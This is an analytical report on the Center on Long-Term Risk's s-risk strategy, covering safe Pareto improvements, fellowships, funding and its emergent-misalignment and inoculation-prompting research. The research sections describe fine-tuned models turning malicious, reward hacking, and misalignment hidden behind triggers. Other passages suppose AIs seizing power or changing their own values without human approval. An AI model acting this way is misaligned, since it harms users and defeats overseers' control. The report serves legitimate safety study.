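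He also says that the offset need not come at the same time, since a group can deal with a side effect later or expect others to. But with s-risks, a later offset may come too late. For example, if the welfare campaign goes first and its side effect helps an AI system seize power, later control work can't undo that. Even starting both at once may not be enough if one intervention works more slowly. If the control work has only an even chance of taking effect in time, its worst-case benefit to control falls from 3 to 1.5, the combined effect on control falls to −0.5, and the hedge no longer guarantees an improvement.

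A hedge also covers only the harms that someone has thought of, and it may be unclear whether the remedy itself does more good than harm. One commenter estimated that a donor who saves a human life could compensate for the farmed animals that person will eat by giving about $600 to a group that campaigns against battery cages. St. Jules liked the approach but worried that such campaigns might do more harm than good in the short term, because more hens die on cage-free farms. Another commenter couldn't think of any intervention that was definitely good in the long run for even one group of beings. St. Jules replied that his example assumes only that each intervention is good in expectation for some group that one can identify beforehand. If no combination of interventions is positive on every plausible view, he would normally keep looking for one, whether or not the search itself is robustly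 good. That search is a form of capacity building, and DiGiovanni's doubts apply to it too.

### Safe Pareto improvements

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has put much of its recent work into safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), an intervention that it thinks avoids the usual ways of backfiring. An SPI is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as its original strategy would have, whatever that strategy was. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea for people who have representatives bargain for them. They asked whether these people could change their representatives' instructions so that nobody ends up worse off, without predicting how the representatives will play.

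Few changes to a game pass this test. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of paying Alice and Bob $5 each instead of letting them play Chicken, a game in which each tries to make the other give way. The payment is better for both if the game would have ended in a crash. But if Alice would have won more than $5, the payment leaves her worse off, so it isn't safe.

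Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of some resource, and each demands 60. If they go to war, the fighting destroys 60 units and each has an even chance of winning the other 40, so each expects 20. Under one kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI), the AIs make the same demands as before but agree in advance that if the demands clash, they will simulate the war and honour the result. The simulated winner takes all 100 units, so each expects 50. If one AI was going to back down and accept 40, it still does, and the simulation never happens. Single combat between champions in place of a battle between armies is a rough historical precedent.

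Another kind of SPI deals with threats. An AI designs its successor to care about something new, called a surrogate goal, such as preventing the destruction of a worthless token. The successor gives in to threats against the token exactly as often as it would to equally credible threats against what its maker really values. If destroying the token is slightly easier for the threatener than carrying out the original threat, the threatener will prefer to threaten the token, and carrying out that threat does no real damage. This matters for s-risks because the original threat might have been to make a vast number of minds suffer.

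#### Why CLR favours them

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which CLR published in April 2026, DiGiovanni calls safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) unusually robust for two main reasons. First, the parties don't have to agree on what a fair division is, and even advanced AIs might fail to agree on that. Second, the SPIs in these examples don't change anyone's demands. Other ways of reducing conflict might raise an AI's demands, which makes conflict more likely, or lower them, which lets others exploit it. The agenda also suggests that a misaligned AI has no clear reason to sabotage research on SPIs, because it would benefit from them too.

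These points concern the parties to the bargain, and an SPI does not guarantee a benefit to anyone else. In the war example, it saves 60 units that fighting would have destroyed, so a winner that uses resources to run suffering minds will have more resources for doing so. For someone focused on suffering, the case for SPIs therefore depends on conflict and threats causing more suffering than the winners would cause with what they save. Many people who work on s-risks think conflict is a major cause, but this is the kind of judgement about the far future that SPIs seemed to avoid.

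DiGiovanni's robustness claim is also weaker than it may sound. He leads CLR's work on SPIs and also argues that people have no impartial grounds for preferring any action to any other. His robustness claim is compatible with this argument if SPIs are merely more robust than other interventions, since robustness is a matter of degree. But someone who accepts his general argument would need a further reason to promote SPIs.

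#### When the parties will accept them

An SPI makes everyone better off if everyone adopts it with their original demands, but each party may still fear that agreeing will leave it worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) models players who submit computer programs that can read one another's code. The programs can renegotiate. They make their original demands and, if these lead to conflict, look for an outcome that both sides prefer. Under mild conditions on what the players believe about each other, each player always prefers to use a program that renegotiates. Under similar conditions, each gets at least as much as it would in the efficient outcome that is worst for it, which is roughly what it would get by conceding everything. This removes the worst results of a failed negotiation, but it relies on a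 degree of transparency that real AI systems might not have.

The main danger resembles moral hazard. If an AI knows that a failed negotiation will lead only to a simulation, it may demand more from the start. Suppose it would demand 50 of 100 units from a rival that refuses to use SPIs, but it demands 60 because it expects most rivals to use them. If it then meets a rival that refuses and demands 50, the demands total 110 and the two fight a real war. Each expects 20 units from the war, instead of the 50 it would have received from a peaceful split.

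DiGiovanni describes two tests for this problem. Participation independence requires an AI to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the SPI. The AI in the example passes, because it demands 60 from everyone. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the demands it would have made if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't take part. The AI fails, because it would then have demanded 50. Researchers disagree on whether the stricter test is necessary. If it is, companies may have to plan an AI's bargaining much more deliberately, because a decision made years earlier could reflect the expectation that SPIs will be available.

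#### How promoting them can undermine them

The Center on Long-Term Risk said in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) that it had refined its understanding of when attempts to promote SPIs "might actually undermine SPIs". In the agenda of the following April, DiGiovanni reports a problem that suggests how this could happen. One of the algorithms in his own paper needs reworking because it offers the other side a fallback outcome unconditionally, which leaves that side with little to lose by bargaining harder. The fix looks straightforward, but nobody had yet formally confirmed it. A company that had built the published version into its AI systems would have invited the aggressive bargaining that SPIs are supposed to avoid.

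Developers who act too early might install a flawed safe Pareto improvement (SPI), but if they wait for a complete theory, an SPI might no longer be possible. Surrogate goals arguably work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If it commits to its demands first, it may have set them when it had nothing to lose from threats against the surrogate. Early AI systems might also rush into commitments that rule out SPIs. For example, two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of something before either can see what the other has done.

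CLR's answer is to ask AI companies only to keep the option of surrogate goals open. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution, but if a war between AIs wiped out humanity, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no humans are left to ask, and thinks it would add very little risk. Safety researchers might still be uneasy about any rule that lets an AI change its own values when it believes it can't reach a human.

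CLR also tests whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs. In *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026), DiGiovanni describes the workflow and what he would count as an unambiguous mistake. He focuses on narrow mistakes in reasoning because training an AI to bargain differently in general could have large side effects. He expects clear mistakes in response to only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and it is uncertain how well the behaviour of current models predicts that of later ones. The tests are therefore most useful for showing safety teams what the problem looks like.

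### Preparing to act when it becomes safe

The test case ended up somewhere between acting and waiting, a general approach that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) calls "strategic readiness". CLR's *2025 Plans* introduced the term for research into when and how interventions robustly reduce s-risks. The work includes forecasting how AI might develop in the near future, planning for different scenarios and modelling what an intervention would do in each. By the end of 2025, CLR also intended to look for ways its own projects could backfire and to monitor for events that would show it was ready to intervene. CLR has not published most of this research, but the distinction between outcome robustness and implementation robustness summarises part of it.

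A group that prepares early is more likely to be able to act once the evidence is in. In the earlier example, a study was worth its cost only if the group had more than an even chance of being able to use the result. Suppose a group has only a 40 percent chance because it would first have to design the intervention and find people to carry it out. The study then has an expected net value of 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. If preparing in advance costs an extra 0.3 and raises the chance to 80 percent, the expected net value becomes 2 × 0.8 − 1.3 = +0.3. *Planning and Preparedness*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, similarly argues that people must develop the tools and plans for an advanced AI crisis long before it arrives.

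For SPIs, a sign of readiness might be that companies have begun to let AI systems make binding agreements with one another, or that theorists have settled which of DiGiovanni's two tests is necessary. A group that writes down such signs beforehand is less likely to act out of impatience or to postpone action forever.

Strategic readiness assumes that the signs will appear before the lock-in and that someone will recognise them, but neither is certain. Companies might keep the relevant agreements secret, or the change from weak to powerful AI might be too quick for a small group to respond. Unawareness is also a problem, because a checklist can contain only the backfire mechanisms that somebody has thought of. A group could see every sign on its list and still be wrong about whether acting was safe. Strategic readiness therefore helps most with uncertainty about the near future, which events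 will resolve, and least with uncertainty about what is good for the universe as a whole. CLR's July 2026 update, *Summer Update 2026*, describes two research streams, one on the personalities of AI models and one on SPIs, and doesn't list strategic readiness as a third.

### AI systems as strategy researchers

If AI systems will soon do research on s-risks, spending years training people may not be worthwhile, because AI could do better research by the time they become capable. This is a strong argument against teaching skills that AI systems are acquiring quickly, such as writing code for experiments. It is a weaker argument against training people to work on questions whose answers can't be tested quickly. In its 2025 plans, CLR expected AI companies to put great effort into building excellent AI engineers and much less into AI that could help with conceptual and strategic questions.

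In the April 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni reported his informal impression that the models available then helped with some tasks but were mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material. He expected that the list of tasks they could help with might soon grow quickly, and companies have since released stronger models. He thinks a longer-lasting obstacle may be that people often can't quickly check whether a conceptual argument is correct, so they don't know which tasks they can trust an AI to do.

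A calculation shows why this could make trained people more valuable. Suppose an AI system produces 100 proposals for reducing s-risks, and ten of them are sound. A proposal picked at random has a 10 percent chance of being sound. A reviewer who accepts 90 percent of sound proposals and 10 percent of flawed ones will accept nine of each, so half of the accepted proposals will be sound. A reviewer who accepts 99 percent of sound proposals and 1 percent of flawed ones will accept almost ten sound ones and about one flawed one, so more than 90 percent will be sound. The AI's speed adds little if nobody can tell sound proposals from flawed ones, and it makes a reviewer who can do so far more valuable.

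CLR is therefore building a benchmark that tests which SPI research tasks models can do. The tasks include finding places where a document confuses two concepts, telling serious objections from superficial ones and repairing errors in theorems. CLR plans to keep the benchmark private for now instead of giving it to AI companies as a training target, because better conceptual reasoning could also serve dangerous purposes. Its staff also plan to collect well-defined open questions to give to models, along with arguments that look convincing but contain subtle flaws.

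This is capacity building, but it takes a few experts months, whereas building a movement takes decades. It favours a few people who know the subject well over many who are still learning it. It could also fail if AI systems become good enough to both write and judge the proposals, since the reviewers would then have little to add. Even then, someone would have to decide that s-risks were worth the computing time. DiGiovanni also worries that the attitudes of early AI systems towards decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, could shape those of later ones, and that mistakes in this area may not correct themselves. If people wait for better AI to settle such questions, earlier AI may already have influenced the answer.

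### Saving money for later

People who don't yet trust any intervention could also save their money until they do. Suppose savings grow by 5 percent a year, and each year there is a 10 percent chance that a lock-in or some other event makes them useless. A dollar saved for ten years is then worth (1.05 × 0.90)^10, or about 57 cents, in expectation. Saving is better than spending only if a dollar that can still be used in ten years does more than about 1.8 times as much good as a dollar does now. If the yearly chance is 1 percent, the saved dollar is worth about $1.47, and saving is better even if opportunities get somewhat worse. Saving therefore makes sense mainly for donors who think lock-in is unlikely to come soon, or who expect to learn a great deal in a short time.

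A donor who expects a short wait can keep money where experts can spend it quickly. Longview, a grantmaker that works on global catastrophic risks, runs a pooled fund whose staff watch for gaps and can respond to urgent opportunities within days. A similar fund for s-risks could pay for an intervention as soon as the signs of readiness appeared. CLR aims to hold twelve months of reserves, enough to protect its staff from a bad year of fundraising but not to pay for a large new project.

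Money can't replace expertise in s-risks. A fund with $10 million and six months before a lock-in could hire engineers, lawyers and lobbyists, but it couldn't hire people with years of experience in s-risks unless someone had already trained them. To spend the money on SPIs, the fund would need someone who could tell the repaired algorithm from the flawed one.

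## What s-risk groups have built, and whether it kept its purpose

Few people have years of experience in s-risks, because only two small organisations train them. These organisations' reviews, grant lists and fundraising appeals record more than a decade of capacity building and show much of it moving towards AI safety in general. This shift may be the influence the founders wanted. It may also be absorption, in which people, research or institutions that one group built end up serving another group's goal.

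### From student group to research centre

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) traces its origins to a student group that started in Switzerland in 2011. It first did research as the Foundational Research Institute, which was founded in July 2013 according to the EA Forum. CLR credits Tomasik with much of the early thinking and says the institute coined the term "s-risk" in 2016. CLR's parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation, also coordinated the effective altruism community in German-speaking countries until 2018. In 2019 the group dropped everything except research on s-risks and moved from Berlin to London.

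The institute took its present name in March 2020. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020) explains that the old name seemed confusing and grandiose for such a small group. The staff put the word "suffering" in the tagline and mission statement but not in the new name, because academics tended to associate it with charity work or activism on present-day problems. Leaving it out of the name made sense for an organisation that wanted outsiders to take it seriously, but it also made it easier for people to work with CLR without caring much about astronomical suffering.

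By the end of 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had the equivalent of about fourteen full-time staff. Its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* budgeted 236,000 Swiss francs a month for 2022, or about $3.1 million over the year, and reported 8.8 months of reserves. Most of this financial security came from one Swiss funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and CLR warned that it might struggle to keep operating at that level without that funder. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* reported a funding shortfall and asked donors for at least $750,000. The staff had already cut the 2023 budget by 30 percent and taken voluntary pay cuts, which stretched the reserves to six months.

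The 2021 review also reports that CLR's best candidate interventions were still "indirect (such as doing more research or building capacity)" or not robust enough to carry out. After about eight years, the research had mainly led CLR to recommend more research. That is discouraging if one expected quick answers, but careful researchers might reach the same result if it is as hard as DiGiovanni believes to tell whether an intervention does more good than harm. CLR admitted that its research had not been systematically evaluated, especially by outsiders, so nobody could easily tell whether the lack of answers reflected the difficulty of the problem or the quality of the research.

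The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is far smaller. *Why Donate to the Center for Reducing Suffering?* (CRS, 2025) put the group's usual yearly budget at about $125,000, roughly a twenty-fifth of what CLR had planned to spend in 2022. When a reader asked how seven people could live on that, co-founder Baumann answered that many were part-time, that they amounted to about five full-time staff, and that he didn't need a regular salary. *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (CRS, 2025) sought $200,000 to expand in 2026.

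CRS has kept closely to its subject. Its books, essays and courses deal openly with s-risks and suffering-focused ethics, and individual donors provide all its money, so it doesn't have to please a large funder or AI company. But it has also had little chance to influence how companies build AI. CLR chose to seek that influence, so the question of absorption mostly concerns CLR.

### Courses, fellowships and grants

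In 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) ran two introductory seminars with about fifteen participants each and held more than seventy individual calls and meetings with promising people. The following year its staff were in contact with over 150 people who might contribute. CLR guessed that five to ten of them (3 to 7 percent) could become really valuable members of the community. It called the community's growth "modest" and said that its caution about how it discussed s-risks limited its outreach.

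CLR later added a Foundations Course and finished the first round in 2025. CRS runs an Intro to S-Risk Fellowship and opened applications for a second round in late 2025.

The summer research fellowship is the main training programme of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Fellows spend about two months on their own project, supervised by a CLR researcher, and receive £4,925 a month. CLR's *Summer Research Fellowship* lists a round for every year from 2020 to 2026, which makes 2025 the sixth, but CLR's review of 2025 calls that year's round the fifth. The largest documented round, in 2021, had fourteen fellows, three of whom took permanent jobs at CLR.

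CLR also advises on or makes grants through a separate fund. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* lists 46 grants between September 2018 and March 2026. Twenty-five paid for research, twelve for study, five for career support and four for time away from teaching. Some of the study grants paid off in just the way that supporters of capacity building hope:

- Caspar Oesterheld received $100,000 during his doctorate in computer science. His 2022 paper with Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements.
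- Anthony DiGiovanni received about $83,000 in 2020 and 2021, which freed him from teaching while he studied statistics. He now leads CLR's work on safe Pareto improvements and is also the most detailed critic of capacity building.
- Niels Warncke received £3,200 in 2024 for a project with CLR staff before he became a fellow. A year later he was leading CLR's empirical research.

The managers also supported people whom they didn't expect to concentrate on s-risks. They gave Johannes Treutlein about $145,000 for a master's degree, while noting that he didn't intend to make s-risks his primary focus. They gave Jaime Sevilla about $12,000 for independent research, expecting that he probably wouldn't focus on s-risks either but hoping for "sporadic contributions". They doubted that a $39,200 grant to the Wild Animal Initiative served their main priorities, but thought it might increase concern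 for preventing suffering. So some of what looks like drift away from s-risks is work that the managers knew was outside that focus when they funded it.

The fund has almost stopped making grants. It made ten in 2024, one in 2025 and two in the first three months of 2026. The last three total about $8,000, and the largest of them was $5,000. In contrast, a single 2021 grant to the University of Michigan was for $251,060, to support research on bargaining between AI agents.

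### Changes at CLR in 2025 and 2026

Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in January 2025. Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor research director. Taylor left at the end of August, and Warncke took charge of the empirical research. The table compares what CLR planned for the year with what it reported at the end.

| Plan for 2025 | Report at the end of 2025 |
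|---|---|
| Hire three researchers | One hire from the fellowship, Daniel Tan |
| Run another summer fellowship | Four fellows, from a record number of applicants |
| Run the Foundations Course again | First round finished |
| Become a leader in one research area useful for s-risks | Papers on AI personas, with follow-up work by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Study when interventions are robust | Frameworks, mostly unpublished |

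CLR kept the fellowship small to protect the quality of its mentoring. It attributed the cuts in community work to staff departures. It continued its career calls but postponed broader activities. It asked donors for $400,000 to hire one to three empirical researchers, one researcher on strategic readiness and a community coordinator.

In the table, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) made the most visible progress on the goal that depended on the wider AI safety field, and the least on growing the community of people who put s-risks first. One year with two changes of leadership is weak evidence of a trend, but CLR's plans for 2026 fit the same pattern. Its *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* (2026) was particularly interested in applicants for empirical AI safety work and encouraged those who knew little about s-risks to apply. It expected to take at most one fellow to work on how to reduce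 s-risks robustly. It still preferred people who were seriously considering a move into s-risk research, so CLR was widening its recruitment without giving up its purpose.

### Research meant to earn a reputation

In its 2025 plans, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reasoned that many promising ways to reduce s-risks run through AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the AI safety community, so it needed expertise that these groups would respect. It gave most of its research effort to what it called "capacity-building research", an empirical programme on language models that outsiders could easily understand and that would create chances to work with AI companies. CLR chose to study the personas that models develop, after also considering the behaviour of several models in long interactions and AI assistants for strategy research.

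#### Emergent misalignment

The choice built on a paper that Jan Betley and colleagues, including Tan and Warncke, published in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned language models, meaning that they trained finished models further on a small, specialised set of examples. In the best-known case, the examples showed an assistant writing computer code with security flaws. The fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, but they also became more likely to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers that promoted anti-human views. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Training on similar code without the flaws did not cause it.

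Rates of misaligned answers vary a good deal with the model and the training data. In a later replication, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent.

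One leading explanation, which OpenAI researchers proposed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is that models learn about many kinds of character from the text they first train on, and bad examples then strengthen the unpleasant ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested this on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. When the researchers strengthened single features directly, well-behaved models gave misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

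CLR staff and fellows extended the original finding. In one paper they showed that examples of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) could also cause emergent misalignment. In a fellowship project, Anders Woodruff showed that the examples needn't contain any bad behaviour, using odd tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

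#### Inoculation prompting

CLR's best-known contribution is a possible remedy, which Tan developed during his fellowship. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained this way uses both Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

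They then tried the method on three sets of examples that cause emergent misalignment: the insecure code, the reward hacking and the odd tastes. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the examples. For the insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors also worked, but a very similar one without that mention did not.

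Tan and his co-authors tested inoculation prompting only on fine-tuning from examples, not on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. They also found that certain instructions at test time could still bring out the misaligned behaviour, so an inoculated model might keep the bad trait and show it only in some contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind such triggers. Maxime Riché, one of Tan's co-authors, also co-wrote a February 2026 post titled *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*. His willingness to publicly question a method he had worked on is a good sign for CLR's research.

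Other results are more favourable. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that models that learned to reward hack with an inoculating instruction scored about the same on tests of misalignment as models that never learned to hack. The researchers also trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this belief, but the belief did not protect it from misalignment.

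#### What the companies took up

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and many others have done follow-up work on emergent misalignment. It says Anthropic found that inoculation prompting prevents reward hacking and the resulting misalignment. On this evidence, CLR reached its goal for 2025. Researchers at leading companies built on its work, and its collaborators have included people at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute.

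It is less clear how much difference CLR made. A second team was working on the same idea, and its paper, Wichers and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), came out in the same month as CLR's and under the same title. Companies would probably have had the method by late 2025 without CLR. The work could still be useful to CLR, which wanted expertise and working relationships and could gain both from a result that somebody else would have found anyway.

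### What the persona work adds for s-risks

AI companies already want to stop their models from becoming malicious, so a group that puts s-risks first needs its own reason to work on the problem. CLR's reason is that a spiteful, sadistic or punitive AI would have a motive to create suffering, while one merely indifferent to people would not. The 2026 fellowship covered the question of how such traits arise, and CLR has unpublished work on the training conditions that might produce spite.

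The two aims can favor different methods. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of training runs produce a misaligned AI, which is indifferent in 9 percent of runs and malicious in 1 percent. Method A reduces only the indifferent cases, from 9 to 4 percent, and method B reduces only the malicious cases, from 1 to 0.1 percent. A company that wants the fewest misaligned models would choose A, because it halves the total to 5 percent while B leaves it at 9.1. Someone who thinks nearly all the expected suffering comes from malicious AI would choose B.

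Most published work on emergent misalignment uses something like an overall measure, which may count bad financial advice, a wish to control people and delight in someone's pain as the same kind of failure. Inoculation prompting may well reduce all three. That would help with s-risks, but so would any other successful work on misalignment, so s-risk donors would have no special reason to fund it. Only an s-risk group is likely to measure cruelty separately and find out which training methods reduce it.

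Some signs suggest that the persona work will lead there. Vetter and his colleagues found villains and scenes of domination in the training text, which are closer to cruelty than to indifference, so studying where personas come from could also help explain where cruelty comes from. CLR's stated research questions are specifically about malicious traits. However, other researchers have so far taken up only the general results.

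### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation, the largest institution that s-risk work helped to create, doesn't present itself as an s-risk institution. It supports research on making advanced AI systems better at cooperating. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, then CLR's main funder, committed $15 million to found it in May 2021, saying that it wanted to improve the quality of life of future generations. CLR had a more specific reason to support the project, since it regards conflict between AI systems as a major cause of s-risks.

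CLR had advised the funder, and three of its staff formed the team that set up the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation's early list of prospective trustees includes Ruairi Donnelly, who chaired CLR's board, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In the same year, the funder also invested in Anthropic, partly on CLR's recommendation. Lewis Hammond, a CLR fellow in 2021, joined the foundation and was its research director by 2026.

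The Cooperative AI Foundation's early grants were close to CLR's interests. According to its *Announcements*, the first major grant was $500,000 to Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, which studies game theory for advanced AI agents. The original funder gave the laboratory another $3 million. A later grant went to Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, for ways to measure how well AI systems can coerce others. The foundation notes that some of the same abilities, such as making commitments credible, also help with cooperation. Another grant of $213,707 supported work at Harvard on AI for negotiation in humanitarian crises. The foundation also helped pay for CLR's inoculation paper, so some of the money CLR had helped attract went back to CLR.

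By 2026 the programme was larger and broader. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers up to $10 million for research on the risks of large numbers of AI agents that belong to different owners. ARIA is a British government research funder, and Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic one. The call covers four areas:

- realistic environments for testing groups of agents
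- the science of how networks of agents behave and fail
- the systems of identity, reputation and commitment that agents use to deal with one another
- ways to monitor and control agents once they are in use

It doesn't mention s-risks. The third area is closest to CLR's concerns, because threats and bargaining between AI systems depend on whether each can make commitments that the other believes. Work on the other areas could prevent accidents and market failures without making a catastrophic conflict less likely.

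Whether this counts as absorption depends on which purpose one starts from. The foundation has kept to its public mission, which has hardly changed since 2021 and never included s-risks. Relative to CLR's reasons for helping, though, it has moved from the conditions for conflict between powerful AIs towards the everyday safety of many interacting agents. Someone who cares only about s-risks could still think it a good investment. If only 4 percent of the $10 million pays for work that makes destructive conflict between AIs less likely, that is $400,000, as much as CLR asked for at the end of 2025. But they would also have to ask whether Google DeepMind and the other partners would have funded the same work without the foundation, since companies that sell AI agents have their own reasons to make them interact safely.

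The funder seems to have stayed closer to its original concerns than the foundation it paid for. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, with assets of about $200 million according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, and is now Macroscopic, the organisation that followed 2026's debate on cluelessness. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* reports about $30 million in grants in 2025 and lists three aims: reducing existential risks from conflict, preventing malevolent or fanatical people from misusing AI, and improving the welfare of AI systems. These match the main causes of s-risks that CLR and CRS write about, although the description doesn't use the term.

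### Where the people went

Over four years, most of the researchers CLR hired had first been through its fellowship. Cook was a fellow in 2021 and became managing director in 2025. Taylor was a fellow in 2022 and later research director. Warncke and Tan also came through the fellowship. Without it, CLR might have had nobody to take over when Clifton stepped down.

Many other fellows went elsewhere, including to the Alignment Research Center, Redwood Research, Rethink Priorities and Longview, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). None of these four organisations has s-risks as its main focus. CLR presents these moves as a reason for donors with broader interests to support the programme, but says it has not systematically assessed how much it changed these fellows' careers.

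The fellowship's website describes seven former fellows in detail. Three took jobs at CLR, one started part-time at the Cooperative AI Foundation, two received grants from the CLR Fund for further study, and one returned to his doctorate in safe AI. CLR chose these seven to show to applicants, so we can't tell from them what fellows usually go on to do. In 2021, the fellows who answered a survey gave an average of 9.9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend the programme to a friend. But people who have lost interest in a subject are less likely to answer surveys about it, and enjoying a summer is weak evidence of what someone will work on five years later.

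Two departures show the pull of larger fields more clearly. Daniel Kokotajlo received one of the fund's first grants in 2018, became one of CLR's three research leads, and left for OpenAI in 2022. He said that he was mostly forecasting AI progress and that this work benefits from being inside a laboratory. He also said that the best thinking on s-risks happened at CLR, and he continued to mentor its fellows and work with its staff. Taylor left for Forethought, another research organisation concerned with the long-term future. CLR reported that she expected to do more good on other priorities and that reducing s-risks would no longer be her main focus, though she planned to look for ways to contribute.

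Kokotajlo and Taylor were among the people who knew the subject best, but they left for different reasons. Kokotajlo moved because his existing work suited another employer, while Taylor changed her mind about what mattered most. If the training helped Taylor reach a better-informed judgement, people who believe in leaving hard questions to successors should count her change of mind as a partial success, even though s-risk research lost its director. For people who wanted to pass on a set of priorities, it is a loss. Two cases can't show how often either kind of departure happens.

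To measure the fellowship's effect, CLR would need to know what the fellows would have done without it. It could follow applicants who narrowly missed a place and compare them with those who narrowly got one, but collecting enough people could take years. Suppose 30 percent of fellows were working on s-risks five years later, compared with 10 percent of the applicants who narrowly missed out. A study would need about sixty people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Collecting sixty fellows would take fifteen years at four fellows a year, or a little over four years at fourteen a year, as in 2021.

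### Telling influence from absorption

Supporters of CLR's approach can say that it did what it set out to do. In its 2025 plans, CLR wrote that the way to reduce s-risks is through AI companies and the AI safety community, so its growing overlap with them means the plan is working. The fund's managers made a similar argument for the 2021 University of Michigan grant, which they hoped would lead more machine learning researchers to study bargaining, whether or not those researchers cared about s-risks. A field this small can't build the most powerful AI systems itself, so it has to persuade the people who do.

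The argument is sound but limited, because we would see the same papers cited by companies, fellows with jobs in AI safety and foundation with famous partners if the purpose had been lost. In DiGiovanni's terms, CLR showed some implementation robustness, since it set out to gain a reputation and gained one. Whether that reputation will reduce s-risks is a question about outcomes.

If a CLR researcher who spends all her time on s-risks moves to an AI company where she spends only a tenth of it on them, the move is worthwhile if an hour of s-risk work inside the company does more than ten times as much good as an hour outside it. That is plausible if she helps decide how the company trains its models, but implausible if she writes general safety tests and never raises the subject.

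The best evidence of influence would therefore come from cases in which the aims conflict. Suppose a company adopted something like method B, which makes cruel AIs rarer but does little for the overall misalignment score, or kept open the option of safe Pareto improvements, which few people outside the s-risk field had asked for. Either choice would be hard to explain without the influence of people who care about s-risks. At the end of 2025 CLR was still drafting the policies it wanted to propose to companies, so the lack of such cases up to then is only weak evidence against influence. It would become much stronger evidence if there were still none several years after companies had received the proposals.

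Records of how former staff and fellows spend their time would also help. CLR could ask them every few years what share of their work concerns s-risks, whether s-risks have changed any of their decisions, and whether they would return if CLR had a suitable job. The answers would be more informative if CLR had written down in advance what it expected. Its goal for 2025, to be a leader in one useful research area by the end of the year, was specific enough to check, but it was about CLR's reputation. A similarly specific goal for s-risks might be that two AI companies test their models for spite by the end of 2027 and can say who persuaded them to do it.

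The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) leaves much of its research unpublished because it thinks drawing attention to s-risks could do harm. It concedes that this makes an informative public review of its progress difficult. A donor may therefore be unable to tell whether such a group has quietly influenced an AI company or become an ordinary AI safety organisation. A few trusted outsiders could read the private work, as reviewers do for confidential research elsewhere, and report how well each description fits. They would need to understand s-risks without having worked for CLR, and there are still few such people after more than a decade of training.

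## Whether research and growth can make s-risks worse

Research and recruitment can increase s-risks as well as waste money. When a former fellow moves to an organisation that doesn't work on s-risks, the field loses part of its investment, but the risks don't increase. A research finding, however, can help someone who wants to cause suffering, and a campaign can hasten the technology it warns about. Both can happen while everyone involved still cares about reducing suffering, so a group can't rule them out by checking that it is still committed to that goal.

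### Large effects in either direction

In *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, Teo Ajantaival writes that reducing s-risks could be the best thing we ever do and increasing them the worst, so we should avoid acting prematurely. Tomasik makes a more modest claim about charities in general, guessing that some are 5, 10 or even 100 times as valuable as others and that some do harm on a similar scale. He also thinks that someone who studied a charity for many years would almost never conclude that its expected effect was exactly zero, because the good and bad effects would have to cancel perfectly.

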